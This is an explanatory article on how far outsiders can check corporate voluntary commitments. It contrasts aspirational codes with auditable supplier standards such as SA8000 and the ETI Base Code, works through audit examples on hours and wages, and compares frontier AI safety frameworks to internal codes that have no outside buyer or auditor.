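# Auditable Supplier Standards and Aspirational Codes: What Outsiders Can Check in Corporate Voluntary Commitments

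## Corporate codes, supplier audits and AI safety frameworks

A corporate code of conduct sets out a company's standards for how it, or the firms it deals with, will do business. Companies have written codes on bribery, pollution, child labour and much else, mostly without being legally required to. Lawyers class these codes as soft law, meaning rules that guide behaviour but that a court will not ordinarily enforce. Vandenbroucke (2025), in *Navigating corporate responsibility in global supply chains using codes of conduct*, stresses the difference between internal codes, which address the company's own employees, and supplier codes, which set out how the outside firms that sell to the company must behave. The buying company usually drafts the supplier code alone.

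Wording matters as much as the addressee. An aspirational code states aims or principles but leaves open what would count as a breach. An auditable standard sets requirements precise enough that a competent checker can decide from evidence whether a company meets each one. Many documents mix the two. An older version of Nike's supplier code offers general principles that establish "the spirit of our partnerships", and then has each contractor certify that it employs nobody below the local minimum age or school-leaving age, and in no case anyone under 14. An inspector can check the age requirement against birth certificates but has no comparable way to check whether a contractor follows the general principles.

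### Buyers, suppliers, auditors and certifiers

Most of the experience with supplier codes comes from the clothing trade, where the buyer is the brand or retailer whose name is on the label and the supplier is the factory that sews the clothes. The buyer often owns no part of the factory but has a great deal of power over it. Jenkins (2001), in *Codes of Conduct*, points out that buyers already dictated delivery dates, quality and design to factories on the other side of the world. That made it easy to argue that they should also answer for how those factories treat their workers.

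Levi Strauss & Co.'s *2025 Supplier Code of Conduct Implementation Guidebook* (2025) shows how a buyer can use that power systematically. The company gives each requirement one of four ratings. Employing a child under 15 is a "Zero Tolerance Violation". A factory that does so cannot win a first order, and an existing supplier must correct the violation immediately. A shortage of emergency exits is rated one level lower, and the factory has a month to fix it before the company treats it as zero tolerance too. The next rating allows two months. The mildest, for matters such as incomplete written policies, allows four to six months and does not block orders.

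Levi Strauss also suggests how an assessor might verify each requirement, from a list of five methods: looking around the site, reading records, interviewing managers, gathering information from workers and consulting outside sources. The requirements themselves make verification easier. For example, a factory must keep a copy of a birth certificate, identity card or school certificate in every worker's file, which the assessor can check. The company can drop existing suppliers, but tries to do so only when they refuse to correct a serious violation or lack the means to.

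The inspection, called a social audit, checks a workplace against a labour or safety code using records, interviews and a site visit. A finding that the factory does not meet a requirement is called a non-conformity. Some buyers send their own staff, while others use an audit firm. An audit by a firm that is neither the factory nor its customer is a third-party audit. The OECD study *Making Codes of Corporate Conduct Work* (2001) describes the firms that had entered this business by the turn of the century, including big accounting firms, inspection companies such as Bureau Veritas, specialist monitoring groups and forensic investigators. Critics complained that the accountants could check wage records but knew little about interviewing frightened workers or spotting safety hazards.

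An auditor may only report findings, but a certifier issues a certificate, a formal statement that an organisation met a particular standard at the time of the audit. DNV offers this service for SA8000, an international standard for working conditions, on its page *SA8000 Certification*. Certification also involves a standard-setter, which writes the requirements, and an accreditor, which decides who is fit to certify. For SA8000, a single agency at first both wrote the requirements and accredited the certifiers.

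### How supplier codes arose

Jenkins recounts that in the 1970s governments, particularly in developing countries, wanted international rules for multinational companies. The United Nations drafted a code, but governments never agreed on it. Two voluntary texts from the period survived, a set of OECD guidelines from 1976 and a 1977 declaration by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Companies meanwhile wrote their own codes. American regulators had been investigating corporate bribery, and more than half of the 174 company codes in a 1978 survey dealt with questionable payments, while only 14 per cent touched on social matters.

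During the 1980s most governments stopped trying to restrain multinationals and competed to attract them. Companies moved production to contractors in poorer countries, and the risk of scandal moved with it. Levi Strauss had long sewn clothes in its own factories, but by 1991 it used almost 700 outside contractors, mostly in Asia and Latin America, according to *Levi Strauss & Co. Global Sourcing Guidelines* (Baron and Adams, 1994). It dealt with them on quality and delivery but not on the wider range of issues it handled in its own plants, and some executives worried about damage to the brand. The company issued its sourcing guidelines in 1991, though Jenkins dates the part that binds suppliers to 1992. Its chief executive, Bob Haas, said in 1994 that one television exposé could undo years of work building customer loyalty.

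Nike grew by designing and marketing shoes at home while other firms made them abroad. *Beyond Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Locke and Romis, 2006) gives Nike's workforce in 2004 as 24,291, while its suppliers employed more than 600,000 people in 51 countries. When reports of underpaid workers and dangerous plants began to appear, Nike's managers answered that these people did not work for Nike and were not its responsibility. They abandoned that position in 1992 and wrote a supplier code, but the scandals continued and came to include child labour in Cambodia and Pakistan. In May 1998, six years after the code was written, Nike's co-founder Phil Knight acknowledged in a speech that its product had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse". Nike raised its minimum age to 18 in shoe factories and 16 elsewhere, and built up a compliance staff of 90 to inspect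 suppliers.

Scandals at home, such as the near-slavery of garment workers at El Monte, California, added to the pressure. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Cites Labor Law Violators in Garment Industry* that the Labor Department had published its first national list of clothing contractors that had broken labour law, along with the manufacturers that used them. Federal investigators were pressing retailers to accept some of the blame.

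The value of the new codes was already in doubt, and Congress ordered a review, which became the U.S. Department of Labor's *A Solution to the International Child Labor Problem?*. Of the 42 large clothing companies that gave usable answers, 36 had a policy against child labour in the goods they imported, but few had detailed provisions for monitoring it. Some companies visited factories. Others relied on what the department called contractual monitoring, in which the supplier signs a guarantee that it complies, and some of these had no way to check the guarantee. Officials then visited 70 plants in six countries that were sewing for the American market. Managers at about two-thirds knew that such codes existed, but only 21 plants displayed one, and few workers had heard of them. The vast majority of the companies told the department that they had never found a breach of their child labour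 rules, but with so little monitoring, this is weak evidence that no breaches had occurred.

Campaigners concluded that companies should not write the rules, pay for the inspections and announce the results on their own. The Ethical Trading Initiative summarizes the complaints of the time in *ETI's origins*: companies drew up codes unilaterally, some codes left out basic ILO standards, and monitoring was piecemeal and usually at the companies' own expense. Three attempts to fix these problems followed within three years.

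The first was a common standard. In 1996 the Council on Economic Priorities, an American group that researched corporate responsibility, created an advisory board to write workplace rules that any factory could adopt, according to *Social Accountability International (SAI) and Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS)* (Ito, Katz and Wegemer, 2014). In May 1997 the council set up a separate agency, which tested a draft in the United States, Mexico and Honduras and published it as SA8000 that October. The agency, later renamed Social Accountability International, went on to accredit the first organisations to audit against the standard, according to its *10th Anniversary Report*. Its *Now Available* (2026) describes the current edition, which dates from January 2026, as built around "aspirational human rights principles". The best-known auditable standard in the field therefore starts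 from broad aims, and the agency adds a library of documents, metrics and other evidence by which an assessor can judge whether a workplace conforms.

British companies, including Sainsbury's and The Body Shop, founded the Ethical Trading Initiative in 1998 with trade unions and charities, and with government backing, to agree on how companies should put their codes into practice. The Fair Labor Association followed in the United States in 1999, growing out of the Apparel Industry Partnership, which the Clinton administration had brought together in 1996. In April 2000, the U.S. Department of Justice listed Nike, Reebok, the National Consumers League and the Lawyers Committee for Human Rights among the partnership's members. The association inspects factories against a shared code and posts the results on its website, which few brands did at the time.

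These bodies added a layer on top of the brands' private programmes without replacing them. Codes and monitoring also spread far beyond the companies involved in the scandals. Esbenshade (2012) wrote that tens of thousands of clothing factories had worked under them for a decade or more.

### AI developers and the missing buyer

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train some of the most capable AI models. Several have published a frontier AI safety framework, a policy on how the developer will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A typical framework uses capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The developer tests a model against these thresholds and decides what protection it needs.

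A framework of this sort resembles a supplier code in that it began as a voluntary promise, concerns harm to people outside the company, and leaves readers wondering whether the company keeps it. But the parties have different roles. Under a supplier code, the buyer writes the rule and the factory must follow it. An auditor from outside the factory looks for breaches, and the buyer can move its orders elsewhere. According to Locke and Romis, the system is supposed to work because audits produce information that campaigners use to press the brands and the brands use to press the factories. The OECD found that 73 per cent of the supplier codes it examined mentioned some penalty, most often the end of the contract.

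The buyer is not a neutral judge, because a brand that depends on a cheap factory may prefer not to learn too much about it. Locke and Romis note that brands and suppliers can share an interest in hiding violations. Still, someone other than the factory writes the rules and reads the records, and the factory could lose business if it breaks the rules.

An AI developer has no equivalent of the buyer who audits a supplier. It writes the framework, applies it to its own models, usually runs the main tests with its own staff and leaves the decision to its own managers. A business that pays to use a model can switch to another developer, but it does not send inspectors into the developer's offices and ordinarily has no contract that requires the developer to follow the framework. Outside reviewers sometimes get access, on terms the developer largely sets, and governments have begun to legislate.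 But these checks are added to the arrangement, whereas a buyer in a supply chain has leverage from the first order.

This places safety frameworks closer to the internal code than to the supplier code, and internal codes have a poor history of outside checking. The OECD compared 96 codes that companies wrote for themselves with 22 that they wrote for suppliers. Only two of the 96 mentioned monitoring by an outside body, compared with 23 per cent of the supplier codes, and even those tended to reserve the right to send an independent inspector without promising to send one. The count is a quarter of a century old and covers what the codes contained, not what the companies did. Still, the gap is wide and, as one would expect, companies were readier to accept outside inspection of their suppliers than of themselves.

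Self-interest is only part of the explanation. According to the OECD study, outsiders cannot see some kinds of misconduct. Two parties to a bribe can hide it from any visiting auditor, so companies rely on compliance officers and on employees who report what they know. The same may be true of parts of AI development, where the relevant facts are in internal test results and staff conversations.

Companies' own financial accounts are a large exception. Outside auditors routinely examine them, and can do so because over more than 150 years accountants, lawmakers and stock markets have settled what accounts must contain, which steps an auditor must take and what the auditor may then declare. Outsiders can therefore check a company's own conduct, but they need something definite to check it against.

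To check a voluntary promise, whether about fire exits or dangerous AI models, an outsider needs to know whether the text defines a breach, whether evidence of a breach exists, whether the checker can get that evidence, and whether anyone reports the result. Decades of factory audits offer evidence on all four questions. The clothing industry also learned from experience that it matters who pays the checker and who acts on a bad finding. For AI developers, the newer questions are how much a reader can establish from what the companies publish, what more a reviewer can learn from inside, and when, if ever, someone else can hold a company to a voluntary promise.

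## What makes a commitment auditable

Few promises are as easy to check as a factory's minimum working age. Two auditing standards describe most of what auditors need before they can check anything.

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), better known as ISO 19011, is published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. It defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far an organisation meets the audit criteria, which are the requirements the auditor compares the evidence against. Objective evidence is data that support a fact, and an auditor may get it by observing, measuring, testing or reading records. If the evidence shows that the organisation falls short of a requirement, the auditor records a non-conformity. ISO's definition covers a company's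 audits of itself and a customer's audits of its suppliers as well as audits by outsiders.

ISO's list of possible audit criteria includes laws, published standards and policies that the organisation wrote for itself. A company could therefore ask for an audit against a one-line policy of treating everyone fairly. ISO also expects auditors who work separately to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances, which such a vague policy would make unlikely, but its definition of audit criteria does not rule the policy out.

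The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers accountants' checks of things other than past financial results, such as a company's environmental record. An accountant may give assurance, meaning added confidence for the people who rely on the check, only if the criteria are "suitable". Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

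Working hours can illustrate what each of these words means. Relevant criteria help the report's users make decisions. A rule that a factory must post its shift times would be easy to check but of little use to a buyer who wants to know how long people work. Complete criteria leave out nothing that could change those decisions, so a limit on contracted hours that ignored overtime would be incomplete. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners would get reasonably consistent measurements of the same thing. They are neutral if they do not bias the result. A limit on average hours would not be neutral if the factory could choose which weeks to count. Finally, the people who receive the result must be able to understand it.

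The IAASB states that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. An accountant who finds the criteria unsuitable must not accept the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. If only some of a company's promises have suitable criteria, the accountant can report on those alone, and may have to make clear that the report does not cover the rest.

### The four questions

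The IAASB sets other preconditions besides suitable criteria. Those preconditions and ISO's definition support four questions to ask of any commitment: does the text define a breach, does evidence of a breach exist, can the checker get that evidence, and does anyone report the result of the check? The questions are this reference's own, and neither ISO nor the IAASB sets them out in this form.

A promise is an auditable standard if its text defines what counts as a breach. This test is a simplified version of the rule on suitable criteria.

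Evidence can be missing for ordinary reasons. The IAASB mentions poor information systems, a company's document retention policy, and a practitioner who arrives too late to see what happened. It also expects less objective evidence about the future than about the past, which is a problem for a promise about what a company will do later.

The IAASB suggests that the practitioner ask the company to agree in advance that it must hand over all the relevant information it knows of and allow unrestricted access to its people. It warns that relationships between the parties can limit this access. For example, an auditor hired by a brand may depend on the factory's goodwill to see the payroll.

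The question about reporting is stricter than the IAASB's standard, which requires a written report but allows it to go only to its intended users, who could be a single customer. Workers and the public may never see it. A reader also needs to know how much work the practitioner did. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough to give an opinion on whether the company's account is right. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less and says only whether anything came to light to suggest that the account is materially wrong. A company cannot get around vague subject matter by choosing limited assurance, because the IAASB holds that a subject unfit for one level of assurance is unfit for the other.

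Only the question of what counts as a breach concerns the wording of the promise. A precisely worded rule can still go unchecked if the company keeps no records, refuses entry or withholds the report. But even full access will not help an auditor who does not know what would count as a breach.

### Binding, public and results-based rules

A commitment can be precise without being binding. SA8000 is voluntary, yet it limits regular work to 48 hours a week, while many laws oblige people to take "reasonable care", a phrase that can take a court to apply. ISO uses "compliance" when the criteria come from law and "conformity" when they do not, but the auditor does much the same work in both cases. Legal status matters when a rule is vague, because a judge can settle what a vague law means for everyone, whereas usually only the company that wrote a vague corporate code has the authority to interpret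 it.

Publishing a promise does not make it auditable. A page of published principles may give no one a way to find a breach, while a confidential purchase agreement can set exact limits that an auditor with a copy can check. The IAASB accepts criteria that only the parties can see, such as the terms of a contract, provided that the report alerts readers to the restriction. When the criteria are confidential, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the auditor applied a demanding standard or an easy one.

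Finally, a rule's precision is a separate matter from whether it regulates results or processes. Social Accountability International (SAI) has been moving SA8000 towards results. SAI's *What has changed in the SA8000:2026 Standard?* (2026) explains that the 2014 edition prohibited labour-only contracting, in which a contractor supplies workers and little else. The 2026 edition allows any employment model that meets certain conditions, among them that the arrangement is transparent, predictable and convenient to workers. An auditor can spot a forbidden type of contract more reliably than she can measure convenience, so in this case the change made the rule somewhat less precise. But the 48-hour limit also regulates results, and it is among the easiest rules in the standard to check. Some rules about how an organisation runs itself are very hard to check, such as SA8000's requirement that the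 make-up of management be "adequately representative of stakeholders".

### Working hours, from aim to finding

Suppose a company promises only that "working hours should not be excessive." A factory manager may consider 70 hours a week normal in the busy season, while a campaigner may think 50 too many, and both readings fit the wording. An auditor could collect every time card and still have no limit to check them against.

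The Ethical Trading Initiative's (ETI) *Base Code clause 6* uses almost the same words as a heading, but it also sets numerical limits. It caps contracted hours, excluding overtime, at 48 a week and total hours at 60 in any seven-day period. Workers must have at least one day off in every seven or, where national law allows, two in every 14. SAI's *SA8000:2026 Standard for Decent Work* (2026) also limits regular hours to 48 a week but caps overtime separately, at 12 hours. In both documents, stricter national law takes precedence.

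SA8000's limits of 48 regular hours and 12 overtime hours add up to ETI's 60-hour total, but a week can meet one set of limits and break the other. A worker with a 40-hour contract who works 18 hours of overtime has worked 58 hours, which is within ETI's total but over SA8000's overtime limit if hours beyond the contract count as overtime.

An auditor can use three main kinds of evidence. Time records, such as punch cards or fingerprint scans, show when people came and went. Payroll shows how many hours the factory paid for and at what rate. Interviews show whether workers confirm those figures and whether they could have refused the overtime. When sources conflict, the IAASB requires the practitioner to work out what further checks would resolve the matter. If a time card shows Sunday off but a worker remembers sewing that day, the auditor would need to check production logs or the gate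 register.

The records below are invented. Both workers have 48-hour contracts, eight hours a day from Monday to Saturday.

| Worker and week | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A, week 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 65 |
| Worker B, week 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 58 |
| Worker B, week 2 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 59 |

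ETI limits work to 60 hours in any seven-day period. Worker A's time card shows 65 hours, the payslip shows 17 hours of overtime, and the worker confirms both in a private interview. The auditor records a non-conformity and cites the clause and the documents. The result is the same under SA8000, which limits overtime to 12 hours.

The manager objects that a late delivery of fabric caused a rush. ETI allows weeks of more than 60 hours only if four conditions are all met. National law must permit them, and so must a freely negotiated collective agreement with an organisation that represents a significant part of the workforce. The employer must take appropriate safeguards for workers' health and safety, and must be able to demonstrate exceptional circumstances. "Appropriate" and "exceptional" are both open to argument, but this factory has no collective agreement, so the exception does not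 apply and nobody has to decide whether late fabric is exceptional. ETI also says that seasonal work, the most common excuse, does not count as exceptional because the employer can foresee it.

Two competent auditors would agree about Worker A but might disagree about Worker B, whose calendar weeks both stay under 60 hours. ETI's limit covers *any* seven-day period, and B worked 69 hours from Thursday of the first week to Wednesday of the second. An auditor who counts rolling periods would record a non-conformity. One who adds up calendar weeks would not, and could cite ETI's guidance, which in one place restates the limit as applying to "any one week". SA8000 normally counts overtime by the work week, so B's 10 and 11 hours of overtime pass. ETI concedes in *Working Hours Clause Revision*, its guide to the current wording, that the clause is one of the hardest in the Base Code to interpret.

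ETI and Sedex, a separate organisation that also uses the Base Code, disagree about how auditors should treat overtime pay. ETI requires a premium for overtime and recommends at least 125 per cent of the normal rate. If a factory pays less than that, ETI wants the auditor to raise an observation, which is milder than a non-compliance and prompts the buyer and factory to talk, since there may be good reasons for the lower rate. Sedex allows auditors to record a non-compliance because it fears that buyers will overlook an observation. The same payslip can therefore lead to different results under the same code, because the word "recommended" leaves the status of the 125 per cent figure unclear.

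Indirect evidence can make some requirements that seem subjective easier to check. Overtime must be voluntary, for example, but no record shows a worker's state of mind. ETI's guidance lists what an auditor can check instead: whether the gates are unlocked at the end of the normal shift, whether any company bus leaves then, whether workers can meet production targets within standard hours, and whether the factory keeps a record of workers' consent. Any one of these could mislead, but together they give two auditors a fair chance of reaching the same view.

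A precise limit is no protection against a forged time card, and factories have passed audits shortly before deadly fires.

### Where real documents fall

The United Nations Global Compact is close to the aspirational end. Companies that join pledge support for ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. One principle asks businesses to support and respect internationally recognised human rights. Part of its appeal is that a company with thousands of factories and one with a single office can both sign up to it, but no auditor could say at what point either had violated it. The initiative does expect members to report on their progress each year, and anyone can check whether a report has arrived. Finding out whether members behave better after joining requires empirical research.

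The ETI Base Code mixes auditable and aspirational wording. ETI (2014) bars employers from making workers hand over deposits or identity papers, and an auditor can check who holds the workers' passports. Shortly afterwards, it calls for employers to adopt "an open attitude" towards trade unions. An employer who sacks organisers clearly lacks one, but many cases are less clear, such as a manager who is polite to the union but does nothing to help it.

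In the 2026 edition of SA8000, SAI has tried to separate the two kinds of wording formally. Each section has principles, which describe broad rights, and criteria, which set requirements. The principles give context, and SAI tells certified organisations that the principles "cannot be audited". But one of the standard's foundational criteria, which SAI says auditors will assess, requires the organisation to respect the principles. An auditor who takes that criterion literally has to judge the statements that SAI says cannot be audited. The ordinary criteria also vary in how easy they are to test. The minimum age is easy to test, but the requirement that schedules be "predictable and convenient to personnel" is not.

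Nike's Code of Conduct for suppliers is short, and its much longer Code Leadership Standards turn the Code into detailed requirements. Someone who read only the Code would underestimate how much of it an auditor can check, so a fair assessment of a company has to include the detailed documents that support its code. It also makes more sense to judge individual clauses than whole documents.

### Hard cases

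A living wage is, roughly, pay that supports a decent standard of living. SA8000 requires it but cannot set a single figure, since rent and food cost more in some places than others. Two auditors making their own estimates would probably get different answers.

SAI solves this by ranking the sources of the living wage figure. *SAI Notification 3* (Lamoureux, 2026), a set of instructions to certifiers, puts estimates from the Anker Research Institute first, including benchmarks based on extensive local fieldwork. Estimates from other outside bodies come next, if they follow ILO principles. A figure calculated by the factory or the auditor is the last resort. Whoever calculates it must document the method well enough for a competent third party to reproduce the result, and even then the figure cannot support a finding of full conformity. Where a current Anker figure exists, two auditors should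 therefore agree on whether a wage falls short.

They may well disagree about why it falls short. A shortfall always counts as a non-conformity, but the factory gets more time if the cause is "genuinely external", such as the low prices that buyers pay. SAI's *What Does It Mean to “Respect” Rights to Living Wage* (2026) illustrates this with two invented companies. At the first, 20 per cent of workers earn less than the benchmark. The company restructures pay and cuts costs until only 8 per cent do, all of them contract workers, and draws up a plan for the rest. It could keep its certificate and have up to five years to close the gap. The second company, which pays the legal minimum, has never calculated a living wage and has no plan, would have four months.

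SAI chose two easy examples. Most factories will fall between them, and the auditor will have to judge from profits, investment and bargaining power whether the owner could have paid more. The wage gap is much easier to audit than the owner's excuse for it. This difficulty has limited practical effect for now, because certifiers may note gaps under these instructions but cannot record non-conformities until 1 July 2027.

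Collective bargaining can also satisfy the requirement. If independent representatives freely negotiate a wage, SAI accepts it as a living wage for the workers the agreement covers, even if it is below the benchmark. The auditor then need not argue about the cost of living but must judge whether the representatives are independent.

That judgement is hardest where the law forbids independent unions. China, for instance, recognises only unions that belong to a single official federation. SA8000 requires organisations to respect workers' right to form and join unions of their own choosing, but a factory cannot grant a right that the state denies. Where the law merely differs from the standard, the organisation applies whichever rule benefits workers more. Where the law contradicts the standard, the organisation must identify, prevent, mitigate and remedy the risks to workers "to the extent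 permitted by law".

Two auditors in such a factory could agree on whether managers had told workers about their rights, punished anyone for organising or interfered in the choice of worker representatives. They would be much less likely to agree on whether the factory had done everything the law permits, because that depends on how each reads the law and how much risk each thinks a manager should take. Neither could truthfully report that workers were free to form a union. A certificate that lists freedom of association may therefore mean different things in different countries, and a buyer who sees only the certificate will not know which applies.

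Nearly every code, including SA8000, uses words such as "appropriate". SAI's *SA8000:2026 Standard for Decent Work Supplemental Definitions* (2026) gives "appropriate", "adequate", "reasonable", "timely" and similar words a single meaning, which is that the organisation's actions must sufficiently address the relevant risk, given its context. An auditor using this definition must judge the actions against the risk rather than against what is usual in the trade. But "sufficiently" requires as much judgement as "appropriate" did, and SAI classes the definitions as guidance, so they are not binding.

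SA8000 requires employers to provide appropriate protective equipment. Two auditors who see a man grinding metal without goggles will both record a non-conformity. If he has goggles and a cheap dust mask, one may pass the factory and the other may ask for a proper respirator. Auditors tend to agree about gross failures and differ over half-measures, which are probably what they see most often. A code can reduce this disagreement by naming a technical standard for the mask or a maximum level of dust in the air.

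"Where feasible" is worse, because it gives the company a defence without specifying who decides what is feasible. ETI's clause on long weeks is an exception that an auditor can use, because it lists the circumstances, attaches conditions that produce records, and puts the burden of proof on the employer. Where no one can list the conditions in advance, a code can at least require the company to record, at the time, why it thought a measure was not feasible and who made the decision. An auditor can then check that the record exists, predates the complaint, and gives reasons that match the company's accounts, though she still may not be able to tell whether the decision was right.

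## General aims or audited standards: the arguments and the evidence

A company that writes "where feasible" into its code may be leaving itself a way out, or it may not yet know what is feasible. Defenders of general aims argue that in many fields people know too little to write precise rules, that precise criteria lead companies to tick boxes, that modest requirements attract firms that demanding ones would put off, and that even a loosely worded public promise puts pressure on a company to keep it.

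### The case for general aims

The argument from immature knowledge has a respectable basis in law and economics. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares rules, which settle in advance what people must do (such as a speed limit), with standards, which leave a court to settle it afterwards (such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed). Kaplow's "standard" is thus the vaguer text, closer to an aspirational code than to an auditable standard such as SA8000.

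A speed limit takes more work to write than a duty to drive reasonably, because someone has to study the problem beforehand. But the duty is harder to use, since every driver who tries to obey it and every judge who applies it has to work out what it means. Precise wording is therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often, as overtime does in thousands of factories every week. It may not be worth it when situations are rare or unlike one another.

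The comparison with corporate codes fails because a vague code normally has no judge to settle what it means, so its wording may never become clearer.

An industry can also move from general aims to specific requirements without perfect knowledge. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces how the Canadian chemical industry did so. In 1979 the industry's association adopted a nonbinding one-page statement of good intentions. It later asked six task forces of specialists from member companies to turn the principles into working rules. A panel of 12 outside experts and environmental and labour advocates reviewed the drafts, usually six or seven times, and the process produced six codes with 152 elements. The association added internal audits in 1993 and external verification in 1994. According to Moffet and colleagues, the deciding factors were a 1984 poll that revealed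 wide public distrust and that year's disaster at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands. General wording was a sensible place to start, but lack of knowledge does not seem to have been the main reason the industry took so long to move beyond it.

The complaint about box-ticking is partly right. Vandenbroucke links it to goal displacement, in which people lose sight of an aim while chasing the score meant to measure it. A factory may work on its audit rating instead of its working conditions, and some factories forge their records. But removing measurable standards, such as a limit on hours, does not solve the problem, because managers then have no limit to obey. A better remedy is to choose criteria close to the result that matters. With a 60-hour limit on the working week, for example, workers get shorter hours if the factory actually complies, even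 if it does so only to pass an audit.

Low requirements bring in more companies, as the Global Compact shows. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted some version of Responsible Care, the programme that grew out of the Canadian statement, though many of the versions in developing countries had no outside verification. Low requirements also admit companies with no intention of changing. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three resulting problems. Some companies free-ride, enjoying the industry's better reputation without helping to improve it. Poor performers join because membership makes them look like everyone else, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also slacken because nobody can see what they do, which economists call moral hazard. Vague wording makes all three worse, since members cannot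 show that another company has broken a promise.

Stricter standards may also deter fewer companies than their opponents expect. The Canadian association raised its fees, and its members had to train staff, collect data and consult their neighbours. According to an official of the association, only two members had left over the programme as of 1998, and the association had asked one of them to leave for neglecting public outreach. But his count excludes companies that never joined, and many small producers of speciality chemicals belonged to a different association.

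Scholars of corporate communication have done the most to develop the idea that promises create pressure. Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between an organisation's policy and its practice, or between its practice and the result it seeks. Most writers treat such gaps as a failing, but Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* that differences between words and action "are not necessarily a bad thing" and may stimulate improvement, because talking about responsibility can itself change how people behave. When a company announces an aim it has not reached, its staff can work towards that aim and its critics can quote it.

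Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012) studied this process in project finance in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment*. The Equator Principles are a voluntary standard under which banks agree to assess the social and environmental risks of large projects before lending to them. Haack and colleagues examined the stories that banks and outside observers told about the standard, and asked whether a bank that at first only voices support for it becomes trapped by its own statements and ends up committed. The study is weaker evidence about which dams and pipelines the banks went on to finance, because it draws on what people said about the principles.

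The campaign group BankTrack's criticism of the banks is an example of this trap. When the banks issued a draft of the third version of the principles, BankTrack objected that they were financing tar sands, coal-fired power plants and Arctic drilling while claiming to follow "the gold standard" for managing risk. That claim made the criticism stronger. But BankTrack accused the banks of ignoring the danger of climate change, not of breaking a particular clause, so a bank could reply that it had assessed the risks as promised.

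Companies sometimes believe that even vague commitments can harm them. Several Canadian chemical firms at first refused to sign the one-page statement, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use it to decide whether a company had taken proper care before an accident.

Promises may also backfire. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a conceptual article, describes employees who notice that lofty talk and daily practice diverge, and who disengage if managers simply keep repeating the talk. Ethics Unwrapped's *Do You Walk the Talk* reviews psychological experiments in which people who had bought "green" products later cheated more than people who had bought ordinary ones, apparently because they felt they had already shown themselves to be good. A laboratory game is weak evidence about a chemical company, but it is a reason to test whether promises improve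 conduct before relying on them.

### Codes without outside checks

The Global Compact is a good place to look for such an effect because its members are held to their commitments only by their public pledge. Berliner and Prakash (2015), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed almost 3,000 companies from 2000 to 2010 and allowed for the possibility that those joining already differed from the rest. Members did worse than non-members on the more costly and fundamental aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and improved only on the more superficial ones. The pledge may have created some pressure, but companies seem to have responded with the cheapest measures.

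Supplier codes usually contain firmer requirements than the Global Compact, at least for the supplier. Vandenbroucke collected 810 codes that applied only to suppliers, from a sample of 1,241 companies in 30 countries, and had researchers grade each code's provisions for implementation. About 61 per cent of the codes placed obligations on suppliers and none on the company that wrote them. Another 22.5 per cent offered suppliers only recommendations or contained nothing notable about implementation. In 17 per cent, the company shared responsibility for implementing the code, and 3 per cent of all the codes also set out a procedure for correcting breaches. Two researchers graded most of the codes independently and disagreed about only 70.

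Nearly half the codes mentioned audits or visits, but companies still typically "reserve the right" to act rather than promise to, as they did in the older codes that the OECD examined. The buyer's commitments are therefore often aspirational even where the supplier's are auditable. For example, a brand that only reserves the right to inspect factories does not breach its code if it never sends an inspector, although an inspector could find a factory in breach over its fire exits.

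Vandenbroucke then tested whether companies with better provisions in their codes did more in practice, using ratings from KnowTheChain, a non-profit that scores companies on their efforts against forced labour. The comparison produced no conclusive evidence of a link, though companies that promoted collaboration with their suppliers seemed to do better. KnowTheChain rates companies' policies and practices, so the result does not show whether better codes improve workers' lives. It does suggest that a well-written code is not a reliable sign that the company acts on it.

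Findings from suppliers' workplaces are also mixed. Vandenbroucke reviewed 33 empirical studies and found that supplier codes often failed to improve labour conditions, though results varied considerably from place to place. One study of 288 audits at 43 clothing factories between 2004 and 2012 found little or no improvement. Another, of Coca-Cola's sugar cane suppliers in Brazil, found improvement based on 116 audits and 80 interviews. A researcher who interviewed workers at nine Chinese toy suppliers in 2004 found at most marginal gains, but found real ones when he returned in 2009. He linked the later gains to the number of audits, closer surveillance by buyers, trust between buyer and supplier, and outside factors.

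Local conditions seem to matter as much as the code. In a study of 484 audits of Hewlett-Packard's suppliers in 14 countries, for example, results depended on local regulators, a free press and the freedom of civil society. Such studies cannot easily separate the effect of auditing from other differences between factories. Responsible Care allows a cleaner comparison, because the American version ran for more than a decade without independent audits before making them compulsory.

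### Responsible Care before certification

The American chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The Bhopal disaster had damaged companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between companies. Nash studied environmental codes written by American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Such a code protects a shared reputation, which an industry can do by changing public opinion as well as by cutting pollution.

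The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, but the codes specified what companies should organise rather than the results they should achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement with a programme to use less paper in its offices.

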